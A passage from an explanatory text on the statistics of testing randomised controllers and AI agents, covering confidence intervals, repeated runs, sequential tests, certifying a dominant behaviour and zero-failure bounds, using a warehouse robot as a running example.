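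The interval becomes unreliable if the tester recalculates it after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. Suppose she does this with the normal interval. If the robot's first two encounters both end in going round, or both in something else, the interval has no width and she stops. This would end 53% of her studies after two runs, with an interval that is certainly wrong. Requiring a minimum number of runs prevents this, but the interval still tends to be narrow when the observed share happens to be too close to 0 or 1. Budde and colleagues show that even Clopper–Pearson loses its guarantee when the tester stops this way. A sound alternative is to use part of the permitted error on a rough interval for p, and then calculate how many further runs would be enough for any value in that interval.

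### Why repeats cannot replace more situations

So far every run has started from the same situation. Now suppose a company has thousands of aisles. For unknown reasons, the robot goes round obstacles with probability 0.9 in half of them and 0.3 in the other half, so the average over all aisles is 0.6. A tester picks N aisles at random and does R runs in each.

The outcomes vary for two reasons. The aisles have different probabilities, and the variance of these is σ_b² = 0.3² = 0.09. Within an aisle, the robot's own randomness adds a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in one kind and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the other, for an average of σ_w² = 0.15. Repeating the runs averages out the variation within an aisle, but does nothing about the choice of aisles. The variance of the tester's overall rate is therefore

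(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N.

| Aisles | Runs in each | Total runs | 95% margin for the average over all aisles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±21.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | ±13.4 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±13.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |

With 20 aisles the margin can never fall below 13.1 points, because a different 20 aisles would have given a different rate.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between situations:

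ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) here is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. Running each situation an unlimited number of times would multiply the width of the interval by the square root of the ICC, here 0.61, so repeats can narrow it by at most 39%. At an ICC of 1, each situation always ends the same way, so repeats don't narrow the interval at all.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this for language models that write short programs in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, for a total of 15,840 runs. The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence intervals by 23% for the model that gained most and by 14% for the median model. The gain is limited because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed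 all five on about 80% of the problems.

Pooling all the runs as if they were independent hides this. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about these 99 problems only, it was about twice as wide as it should be, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as noise. Likewise, pooling 50 runs in each of 20 aisles gives a margin of 3.0 points, but the correct margin is 13.4 for all aisles and about 2.4 for those 20 alone. When Zhou and colleagues used intervals that allow for the choice of problems, they could not tell apart 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

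The 23% figure comes from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature or more problems that the model solves only some of the time would probably increase the variation within problems. Zhou and colleagues also say their conclusions don't cover agents that use tools over many steps.

For such agents, the ICC can be much lower. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. On GAIA, whose questions can require reasoning, calculation and tools, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. At an ICC of 0.30, repeating each question could narrow the interval by up to 45%.

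Mustahsan and colleagues also treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, which is doubtful. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 with web search answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent. But the total variance of yes-or-no outcomes depends on the success rate, and it is only 0.06 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5. These figures imply that two runs on the same question would disagree about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was quite consistent because it nearly always failed, and its ICC was low largely because its success rate varied little from question to question.

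With a fixed number of runs, the best plan is to use as many situations as possible and run each one once. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over 10. This assumes that new situations cost nothing. If preparing a situation costs c_s and each run costs c_r, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per situation is

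R = √(σ_w² c_s/(σ_b² c_r)).

If setting up a new aisle takes as much effort as 15 runs, the warehouse tester should do 5 runs in each aisle. She needs to know the two variances to use the formula, and she can't separate them if she runs each situation only once. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot study with two or three runs per situation.

### How far the score of a software agent moves

Developers often run an agent once on each task of a benchmark and publish the percentage it solved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this percentage varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. They tested every combination of three language models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results)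 and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all the tasks. This produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of an agent's attempt at a task.

The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 instead of its usual value did not lower the standard deviation between runs for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. In one task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, but only one of them solved the task. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0 (20.4%) than at temperature 1 (31.4%).

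A small improvement between single runs is weak evidence that an agent has got better. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If two controllers each run n times and each controller's scores have standard deviation σ, then each average has variance σ²/n. The difference between the averages therefore has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n).

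The tester declares a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the controllers are equally good, she will do this by mistake 5% of the time. She also wants to notice a real difference of size Δ, say with a probability of 80%. The observed difference then varies around Δ, and it exceeds the cutoff 80% of the time if Δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it. This requires

Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n),

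and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2((1.96 + 0.84)σ/Δ)².

With Bjarnason and colleagues' median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs are 18,000 attempts per agent. The number of runs is sensitive to σ. For a 1-point difference, it ranges from 8 at their lowest standard deviation to 51 at their highest. The formula assumes that the tester knows σ. If she has to estimate it from only a few runs, she needs slightly more runs than the formula gives.

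The same formula works for a rate in one situation, with p(1 − p) in place of σ². To detect a 5-percentage-point difference between two robots that go round about 62% of the time, the tester needs nearly 1,500 encounters for each robot.

These nine runs are enough to tell which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not whether it would also be better on other tasks, because σ measures only the variation between repeats. To find that out, the tester has to compare the agents task by task and measure how much the difference varies between tasks. Both agents face the same tasks, so difficulty that affects them equally cancels out, but variation remains if one agent tends to do well on particular kinds of task.

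### Checking a controller against a stated requirement

Testers often care more about whether a controller meets a requirement than about the exact rate, and they can use statistical model checking to find out. They write the requirement as a formal property that a computer can check on the record of a run, simulate the system many times, and use statistics to infer the probability that a run satisfies it. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, stress that the system only has to be executable, so the method also works for systems too large to analyse exhaustively. But every choice in the simulation must have a probability. If the simulator leaves open which vehicle moves first, for example, the probability of satisfying the property is undefined.

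In *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues applied the method to a controller that drives a car across an intersection. The controller chooses an acceleration when other drivers' intentions are uncertain, and its planning is partly random. The properties being checked can refer to time. One version of the comfort requirement is that acceleration never exceeds a limit, and a more lenient one is that it never stays above the limit for longer than a second. Another property concerns stops inside the intersection, where the car would block traffic.

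In the simulations, the car kept its acceleration within 2 m/s² and crossed without stopping inside the intersection with an estimated probability of 0.9. Quilbeuf and colleagues conclude that the car will most likely comply with traffic law, but that engineers need to find out whether the stops inside the intersection were emergency manoeuvres or faults. They give no margin of error for the 0.9. The Clopper–Pearson interval would be 82% to 95% if the estimate came from 100 simulations, and 88% to 92% if it came from 1,000.

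Suppose a regulator required a success rate of at least 90%. The regulator could pass a controller only if the whole confidence interval lies at or above that threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses this rule for software agents. An agent that succeeds in 95 of 100 runs would not pass, because its Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 88.7%, but one that succeeds in 190 of 200 would, because its interval starts at about 91%. The paper proves that an agent below the threshold rarely passes, but the proof is for Clopper–Pearson intervals, and the tool uses Wilson intervals. Wilson intervals have too little coverage at some rates, so the guarantee does not fully apply to the tool.

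Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test often needs fewer runs, and it lets the tester look at the evidence after each one. She first chooses two rates on either side of the threshold, for instance p₀ = 0.85, which is clearly too low, and p₁ = 0.95, which is clearly good enough. She also sets α, the permitted probability of passing a controller at the low rate, and β, the permitted probability of failing one at the high rate. The test then keeps a running total of the evidence:

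- After a success, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 0.111 here.
- After a failure, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is −1.099.
- Pass the controller when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and fail it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α and β both at 5%, these limits are 2.94 and −2.94.
- Otherwise, do another run.

The car would pass after 27 crossings in a row without a stop inside the intersection. Each stop would add about ten crossings to that number, and the car would fail if it stopped in each of the first three. The test needs a little over 50 crossings on average for a car that succeeds 95% of the time, and about 40 for one that succeeds 85% of the time. A test with the same error limits but a number of crossings fixed in advance would need between 90 and 100.

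Stopping early is safe here because Wald chose the stopping limits for a total that the tester checks after every run. The limits are approximate, however. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Håkan Younes's doctoral thesis, the intended error limits were 20% and 10%, but the formulas guaranteed only 22.2% and 12.5%. The actual error rates in 10,000 simulated repetitions were lower, at 17.5% and 8.2%.

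*Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (2018) uses Wald's test in this way to bound the probability that a robot mispredicts how an obstacle will move. The test saves runs, but it gives only a pass or fail result, without an interval for the rate. Its error limits also don't apply to a controller whose true rate lies between p₀ and p₁. If the car's true rate is 90%, it could pass or fail, and the tester would not learn that it was borderline. She can move the two rates closer together, but with 89% and 91% a test with a fixed number of runs would need about 2,400 crossings instead of fewer than 100.

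## When can the most frequent behaviour be called dominant?

A behaviour can be called dominant in a situation if the runs show, at a stated confidence, that it is more probable than any other. Being the most frequent in the runs is not enough, because a less probable behaviour can occur most often by chance. About a hundred runs are enough for the warehouse robot, because its two most common actions have very different probabilities. When the top two probabilities are nearly equal, it can take tens of thousands of runs to tell which is higher, and a tester who can't do that many should report that she found no dominant behaviour.

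### How a less probable behaviour comes to lead

Suppose another robot goes round the obstacle with probability 0.46, waits with probability 0.44, and otherwise reverses or collides. In about a quarter of 1,000-run studies of this robot, waiting would be the most frequent behaviour.

The lead of going round over waiting grows by 1 when the robot goes round, shrinks by 1 when it waits, and otherwise stays the same. If the two probabilities are p₁ and p₂ and the gap between them is Δ = p₁ − p₂, the average lead after n runs is nΔ, with a standard deviation of √(n(p₁ + p₂ − Δ²)). The more probable behaviour leads in about 95% of studies when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

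n = 1.645² (p₁ + p₂ − Δ²)/Δ².

This gives 22 runs for the original robot, whose gap is 0.32, and about 6,100 for a gap of 0.02. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, as halving a margin of error does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that, with two possible behaviours, any rule with error probability δ needs on average at least a constant times ln(1/δ)/Δ² runs, so a cleverer method can't avoid this growth.

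The formula helps with planning, but the tester doesn't know the gap when she starts, so she has to judge from the runs whether she has enough.

### Plurality and majority

A behaviour has a plurality if it is more probable than each of the others, and a majority if its probability is above one half. The original robot goes round with probability 0.62, so going round has both. For the robot that goes round with probability 0.46 and has a next most probable behaviour at 0.44, going round has only a plurality. A behaviour needs only a plurality to be dominant as defined here.

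Papers on language models often confuse a plurality with a majority. A common technique is to ask a model the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer, which most authors call majority voting even when that answer has less than half the votes. If the right answer has probability 0.40 and three wrong ones have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the right one will win with enough samples. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, incorrectly argues that the vote must end up wrong if the right answer has a probability of one half or less.

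The distinction also affects how many runs are needed. If the counts are in proportion to the true probabilities, the sequential rule described below needs about 110 runs to show that going round is the original robot's most probable action, but about 190 to show that the probability of going round exceeds one half. *CITE* (2026) offers a test of whether an answer named in advance is the single most probable one, and notes that an earlier certificate by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tests a stronger, majority-type condition.

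A high share of the votes is not a confidence level. Corlay and Enttsel (2026), in *How Many Posterior Samples?*, study a system that identifies handwritten digits from incomplete measurements. A generative model produces images that fit the measurements, and a classifier turns each image into a vote for a digit. Suppose the system names a digit when it receives more than 70% of 32 votes. If the true probability of a vote for that digit is exactly 70%, the system will still name it about half the time, and would do so even with 1,024 votes. To keep this error below 5%, the system must require 28 of the 32 votes.

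### Stopping when the leader looks significant

Checking after every run is as risky here as it is with confidence intervals, if the tester stops once the most frequent behaviour is significantly ahead. Suppose two behaviours are equally probable, and she applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each run. By the twentieth run she would have wrongly declared a winner in about 11% of studies, compared with 4% if she had tested only once, after the twentieth run. If she kept adding runs without limit, she would declare a winner in every study, because chance fluctuations always push the lead past the 5% limit eventually.

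One remedy is to make each check stricter. Corlay and Enttsel allowed up to 97 checks and had to set the significance level of each one at 0.0091 to keep the total error just under 5%.

Stopping early is harmless when the remaining votes can't change the verdict. If the rule is 28 votes out of 32, the system can stop as soon as one digit has 28 votes or every digit has five votes against it. Corlay and Enttsel call this curtailment. In one of their comparisons, it cut the average number of generated images from 406 to 154 without changing any decisions.

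Neither remedy works for a tester who can't name a maximum number of runs in advance. She needs an anytime-valid rule, whose error limit holds no matter when she stops.

### The PPR-1v1 rule

Jain, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, give such a rule for finding the most probable of K categories. PPR stands for prior-posterior ratio and 1v1 for "one versus one", because the rule compares categories in pairs. The tester fixes the K categories and the permitted error δ before she starts, and after each run does the following:

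1. Find the two highest counts, s₁ and s₂, and ignore the rest.
2. Calculate the density at 1/2 of the Beta distribution with parameters s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. With n = s₁ + s₂, this equals (n + 1) · C(n, s₁)/2ⁿ.
3. If the result is at most δ/(K − 1), stop and declare the leader the most probable category. Otherwise, do another run.

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each value is for the leading behaviour's share of the runs that end in one of the top two. A low density at 1/2 means the counts fit poorly with a tie between them.

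A betting game shows why repeated checking does no harm. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at even odds on which of two behaviours comes next, ignoring runs that end in neither. For each bet, she splits all her money between the two behaviours in proportion to one plus the number of times each has occurred. Her wealth always equals 1 divided by the Beta density. If the behaviours are equally probable, the game is fair and her average wealth stays at one dollar. By Ville's inequality, the probability that she ever reaches 60 dollars is at most 1/60, however long she plays. If one behaviour is more probable, she is less likely still to reach 60 dollars while the less probable one has the higher count.

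With four actions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.05/3 = 0.0167, which corresponds to 60 dollars. δ is divided by K − 1 because the most probable action could wrongly lose to any of the three others. The tester only has to compare the two most frequent actions, since a leader that beats the runner-up also beats every action with a lower count.

The following counts for the original robot are in proportion to its true probabilities, apart from rounding:

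| Runs | Goes round | Waits | Beta density at 1/2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 15 | 0.342 | Continue |
| 100 | 62 | 30 | 0.028 | Continue |
| 120 | 74 | 36 | 0.011 | Stop: going round is dominant |

The rule would have stopped at around 110 runs, though in a real study it could stop earlier or later by chance. At 100 runs, an ordinary test of 62 against 30 has a p-value of about 0.001, which would be strong evidence if exactly 100 runs had been planned. The rule needs the extra runs because it allows the study to stop at any time.

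For a gap of 0.02, the rule needs about 41,000 runs. This gap is one-sixteenth of the original robot's, so the 1/Δ² relationship alone would multiply the number of runs by 256. The actual factor is about 370, mostly because the rule also has to allow for many more checks.

Jain and colleagues compared their rule, PPR-1v1, with others in simulations at an error limit of 1%. For probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, PPR-1v1 stopped after 218 runs on average, the best competitor after 346, and their main benchmark, an earlier method, after 1,344. They also prove that as the error limit approaches zero, the average number of runs approaches the theoretical minimum.

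Wald's sequential test can be quicker, but it depends on rates that the tester chooses in advance. Jain and colleagues simulated a network of 1,600 computers, some of which returned false results, and queried them repeatedly to find the correct result. A version of Wald's test that assumed at most 10% of the computers were dishonest needed fewer queries than PPR-1v1. But when the dishonest share was higher, Wald's test exceeded the intended error rate of 0.5%, while PPR-1v1 stayed within it.

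### When the number of behaviours is unknown

A software agent can do something on run 80 that nobody had listed as a category. Jain and colleagues therefore describe a version of their rule that does not need K. It splits the permitted error δ into an infinite series of shrinking portions, proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Each newly observed behaviour uses portions not yet taken. In their simulations, this version added few runs.

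Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, handle unseen answers from language models by reserving some probability for them in a Bayesian model. They stop sampling when the evidence that the leading answer is truly the most probable exceeds a chosen ratio. They prove that this rule finds the most probable answer as that ratio and the maximum number of samples both grow without limit. The theorem gives no error probability for a particular ratio, so the rule from Jain and colleagues is better for a tester who needs a stated confidence.

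### A simpler rule that needs more runs

Mouzouni's rule is based on Hoeffding's bound. The tester stops after n runs if the observed gap between the top two shares is greater than

√(2 ln(2Kn²/δ)/n).

The n² inside the logarithm makes the rule safe for repeated checks because it limits the error at the nth check to δ/n². The rule can never stop at the first check, and the limits for all later checks add up to less than δ.

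The table compares the runs required for the two robots, with K = 4 and 95% confidence. The last two rows again assume counts proportional to the true probabilities.

| Method | 0.62 against 0.30 | 0.46 against 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, gap known, bell curve | 22 | 6,100 |
| Fixed number of runs, gap known, Hoeffding's bound | 80 | 20,500 |
| PPR-1v1 | 110 | 41,000 |
| Mouzouni's rule | 330 | 144,000 |

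With four categories, Mouzouni's rule needs 23 runs before it can stop, even if every run ends the same way, while PPR-1v1 needs 10. Mouzouni reports that early stopping roughly halved the cost of questioning language models, with at most 20 samples per question. But at the stated error limit of 5%, the published condition can't be met before the twentieth sample, even if all the answers are the same, so the saving presumably came from a looser version of the rule.

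### Declining to name a winner

Most testers have a limited sampling budget, and some near ties are too close to settle within it. Liu and colleagues designed a rule for language models that sometimes gives no answer. It uses a cautious estimate of the gap, the observed gap minus a margin of error. If the estimate clears a threshold, sampling continues until a set number of identical answers appear in a row, and the rule then returns the most frequent answer overall. If the estimate is still too low after a set number of samples, the rule uses Hoeffding's bound to check whether the remaining budget could settle the question. If not, it gives no answer.

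The more practical of the rule's two settings uses a narrow margin with no proof behind it. In simulations with ten possible answers and a budget of 200 samples, this setting answered 97% of cases when the gap was 0.4, after 39 samples on average. When the gap was 0.05, it refused about 85% of the time, but 23% of the answers it did give were wrong, so letting the rule refuse does not ensure that its remaining answers are reliable.

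The certified setting has a proven limit on the probability of giving a wrong answer, and it gave no wrong answers in these simulations. But with a budget of 1,000 samples, it answered only 3% of cases at a gap of 0.4 and none at 0.2. PPR-1v1 would reach an answer after about 70 samples at a gap of 0.4 and about 300 at 0.2, so the certified setting's refusals come mainly from its wide margin, not from a lack of evidence.

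A tester can better decide when not to name a dominant behaviour by running PPR-1v1 until it stops or her budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, she reports the counts and says that they don't establish a dominant behaviour. The error limit still holds because it doesn't depend on when she stops.

A system that refuses some questions also withholds some correct answers. Liu and colleagues tried the practical setting on 80 school mathematics questions, with up to 16 samples each from a small language model. It answered 65 and got 61 right. The most frequent answer would have been right on 10 of the 15 it refused. On 80 harder questions it refused half, and the most frequent answer would have been right on 26 of those 40. The improvement in accuracy on the answered questions was too small to be statistically significant with so few questions. Refusing may still be worthwhile for a company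 that can pass the refused questions to a person.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing applies the same kind of vote to image classifiers, but the tester adds the randomness. She makes many copies of one image, adds random noise to the pixels of each, and has the classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability under this noise. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, the tester fixes the number of copies in advance, compares the counts of the two most frequent labels with a binomial test, and abstains if the p-value is above the permitted error.

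Suppose 100 noisy copies of an image from the warehouse robot's camera yield 60 labels of "pallet" and 40 of "person". The p-value is 0.057, so at a permitted error of 5% the smoothed classifier abstains. With 61 labels of "pallet" and 39 of "person", the p-value is 0.035, and it returns "pallet".

If the leading label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, there is also a guarantee that no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the guaranteed distance is 0.42. The tester has to estimate p from a fresh set of copies, because the leading label's share tends to be too high in the set used to choose it.

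The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the robot acts on a single label for the original image, the tester has certified a controller that the robot does not use.

### What the certificate covers

A PPR-1v1 result names the most probable behaviour only for the encounter and conditions tested, and the method makes a mistake in at most 5% of studies.

The statement also assumes independent runs. According to Mouzouni's formula, n runs with correlation ρ between them carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 120 runs with a correlation of only 0.05 are equivalent to about 17 independent runs. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that correlated samples can also certify the wrong claim. For example, if every run of a refund agent used the same retrieved document, the runs could show the most probable action only for that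 document.

A certificate does not show that the dominant behaviour is correct. Liu and colleagues note that if a model's most probable answer is wrong, their rule identifies it with the same confidence as a right one, and Mouzouni adds that more samples make such an answer look more certain. In the earlier example with a person crouching in the aisle, the robot ought to wait, but it went round the person in 70 of 100 runs and waited in only 30. The Beta density for those counts is 0.002, so PPR-1v1 would still certify going round as dominant.

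Evidence that the most frequent answer is correct has to come from outside the vote. In Mouzouni's method, a person checks the most frequent answer to each of 50 to 100 sample questions. The share that are right, after a small adjustment, is the system's reliability level. By this measure, the small model GPT-4.1-nano scored 89.8% on school mathematics but 66.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge.

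The certificate also gives no information about the less common behaviours, because PPR-1v1 uses only the top two counts. In the 120 runs that certified the warehouse robot, 74 ended in going round and 36 in waiting. The certificate would be the same whether the robot reversed in the other ten runs or drove into the obstacle.

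## What does a set of runs without a failure prove?

If a controller completes n independent runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 3/n. For the warehouse robot, 1,000 encounters without a collision mean, at the same confidence, that the collision rate is below about 0.3%. This is good evidence against a common failure but poor evidence against a rare one, because a robot that collides on average once in 1,000 encounters would still get through 1,000 without a collision more than a third of the time.

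### The zero-failure bound

If the robot collides with probability p in each encounter, it gets through one encounter safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a small probability δ, such as 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.299%. Logarithms give a shortcut. The equation becomes n ln(1 − p) = ln δ, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

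p ≈ −ln δ/n.

Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

| Clean runs | 95% bound on the collision rate | Chance that a robot with a true rate of 0.01% gives this clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 5% |

The last row also shows that the tester needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

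One collision is still too few to measure the rate precisely. The relative standard error of a small estimated rate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of collisions. Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 collisions, which takes a million encounters. A 95% margin of error of 10% requires nearly four million encounters.

A fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would average five collisions a day, and would almost certainly have at least one on its first day, even though the 1,000 test runs had none. The test results alone would have been compatible with up to 150 collisions a day.

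### The worst of n measured values

The same formula applies when the tester measures a quantity, such as delay, and reports the worst value she saw. If she wants a limit that at least 95% of all delays stay within, the longest of n delays is too low only if all n are below the 95th percentile. The probability of that is at most 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. For the 99th percentile, she needs 299 runs at the same 5% level. Neither number depends on the shape of the distribution.

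For the warehouse robot, the longest of 299 delays would be 60 seconds in about 97% of studies. This limit is therefore usually shorter than the hour-long stop, as is the percentile itself.

Nuclear engineers call this Wilks' formula, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. They simulate an accident in which a reactor loses its coolant, draw the uncertain inputs at random, and check whether the cladding around the fuel would survive. *Best-estimate* analyses of this kind have to show survival with "high probability", and *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* reports that a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide proposes 95% as sufficient. Analysts can therefore run the simulation 59 times and compare the worst result with the legal limit. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* says the method is popular because it is simple and fits existing regulation well.

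The drawback of using only 59 runs is that the worst result tends to lie well above the 95th percentile, as Hallee and Metzroth (2017) warn in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. On a bell curve, where that percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, the formula gave 2.313. An analyst can reduce the excess by doing more runs and using a less extreme result, such as the second-worst of 93, which gives the same 95% confidence.

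Control engineers use the worst of n results to check a controller when they don't know the exact properties of the machine. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to controllers that point a French satellite with four long, flexible appendages. Gravity prevents engineers from measuring the satellite's inertia and the appendages' vibration precisely on the ground, so the software draws these properties at random, calculates the performance for each draw and keeps the worst result. The example settings require 132 draws, which leaves at most a one-in-a-million chance that more than 10% of possible satellites would do worse than that result. The required number of draws doesn't depend on how many properties are unknown.

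For one controller, the worst sampled value of a measure of reaction-wheel speed was 0.13. A separate mathematical analysis guaranteed that no permitted combination of properties would exceed 0.36, so the true worst case lies between the two. Chamanbaz and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of combinations may violate the sampled limit. How small that set is depends on the distribution from which the software draws, and nobody knows how likely each combination is for the one satellite that flies.

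*Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) applies the formula to robots that follow plans written by a language model. An arm scooped sand from one container to another 59 times without a failure, with the containers in a new random position each time. This supports a success rate of at least 95% at 95% confidence. In a simulated exploration task, 100 runs without a failure supported a success rate of at least 95% at 99.4% confidence. The same 100 runs also support a rate of at least 97% at 95% confidence, because the formula allows a higher rate when the tester accepts lower confidence. Benton and colleagues then ran 2,000 more simulations without a failure and presented them as a check on the 95% rate. Those runs would have supported a much stronger claim, a success rate of at least about 99.85% at 95% confidence.

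### Why the average cost can look good

A clean record is most misleading when the missing outcome is the expensive one. Suppose each encounter costs the warehouse 1 cent if the robot goes round the obstacle, 10 cents if it waits, 20 cents if it reverses and $20,000 if it collides. The last figure allows for the occasional injury. The expected cost per encounter is

0.62 × $0.01 + 0.30 × $0.10 + 0.0799 × $0.20 + 0.0001 × $20,000 = $2.05.

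Collisions account for $2.00 of the true average cost. The tester who recorded 627 detours, 291 waits, 82 reversals and no collision would calculate an average of 5.2 cents. The true average is some 40 times higher, far outside her 95% confidence interval of about 4.8 to 5.5 cents.

The error can also reverse a comparison between two robots. A second robot that always waits and never collides costs 10 cents per encounter. In the test it would look twice as expensive as the first robot, but in use it would cost about a twentieth as much.

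As with delays, it helps to report the collisions separately. The ordinary outcomes cost about 5 cents per encounter. The collisions add between nothing and $60 per encounter, where the upper limit is the zero-failure bound of 0.3% multiplied by the $20,000 cost of a collision. She would need about six million runs without a collision to lower that limit to 1 cent.

### A safety examination with 100 episodes

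Testers often require a controller to complete a set of runs without a failure before it passes. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs, called skills, for a simulated two-armed robot. Each skill was then tested on 100 new arrangements of objects on a table. To pass, it had to succeed at least 95 times and cause no safety aborts. The simulator aborts a run if, for example, the robot pushes an object out of the workspace or drops it off the table.

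Bai and colleagues examined 20 skills with their main language model. Twelve succeeded at least 95 times, and seven of those passed. The other five had between one and four aborts each and would have passed without them.

Bai and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 3.6% on the abort rate after 100 episodes without an abort. This is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. A tester who only needs an upper bound can allow the whole 5% error at that end, which lowers the bound to 2.95%.

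A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would pass the zero-abort rule 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 2% would pass 13% of the time. Bai and colleagues don't allow a second attempt, which makes sense because retries would weaken the rule. With three attempts, the skill with the 1% rate would pass at least once about 75% of the time.

They retested four of the skills that had failed, on 300 further arrangements.

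| Skill | Aborts in 100 examination episodes | Aborts in 300 retest episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Put a phone on a stand | 1 | 0 |
| Hang up a mug | 1 | 3 |
| Stack two bowls, one version | 4 | 8 |
| Stack two bowls, another version | 2 | 11 |

The phone skill had probably been unlucky. The two bowl skills deserved to fail, although the examination put them in the wrong order.

A longer test would pass fewer unsafe skills but fail more safe ones. If the rule required 299 clean episodes, a pass would bound the abort rate at 1%, but a skill with a true rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time, up from a tenth under the 100-episode rule. To reduce both kinds of error, a tester has to run more episodes and allow a few aborts.

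### Which n belongs in the formula

The formula takes the number of independent cases of the kind the claim is about, which can be much smaller than the number of runs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) uses an evaluation tool to look for faulty components in a simulated controller. Zhu and Chang checked how often the tool reports a fault where there is none, and it made no such mistake on the 20 components they could assess.

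Zhu and Chang simulated 3,456,000 episodes, but they used n = 20 to bound the false-report rate because repeats can't replace new components. This gives a bound of 13.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes would have given a bound below one in a million.

For the warehouse, 1,000 runs without a failure, with 50 encounters in each of 20 randomly chosen aisles, would give the same bound. Up to 13.9% of the company's aisles could have a feature, such as a reflective floor, that makes the robot collide almost every time.

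### How far a clean test should change a belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers tests in which people send a language model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. She rejects the view that such tests are nearly worthless, and calculates when a test that elicits no harmful answers is informative.

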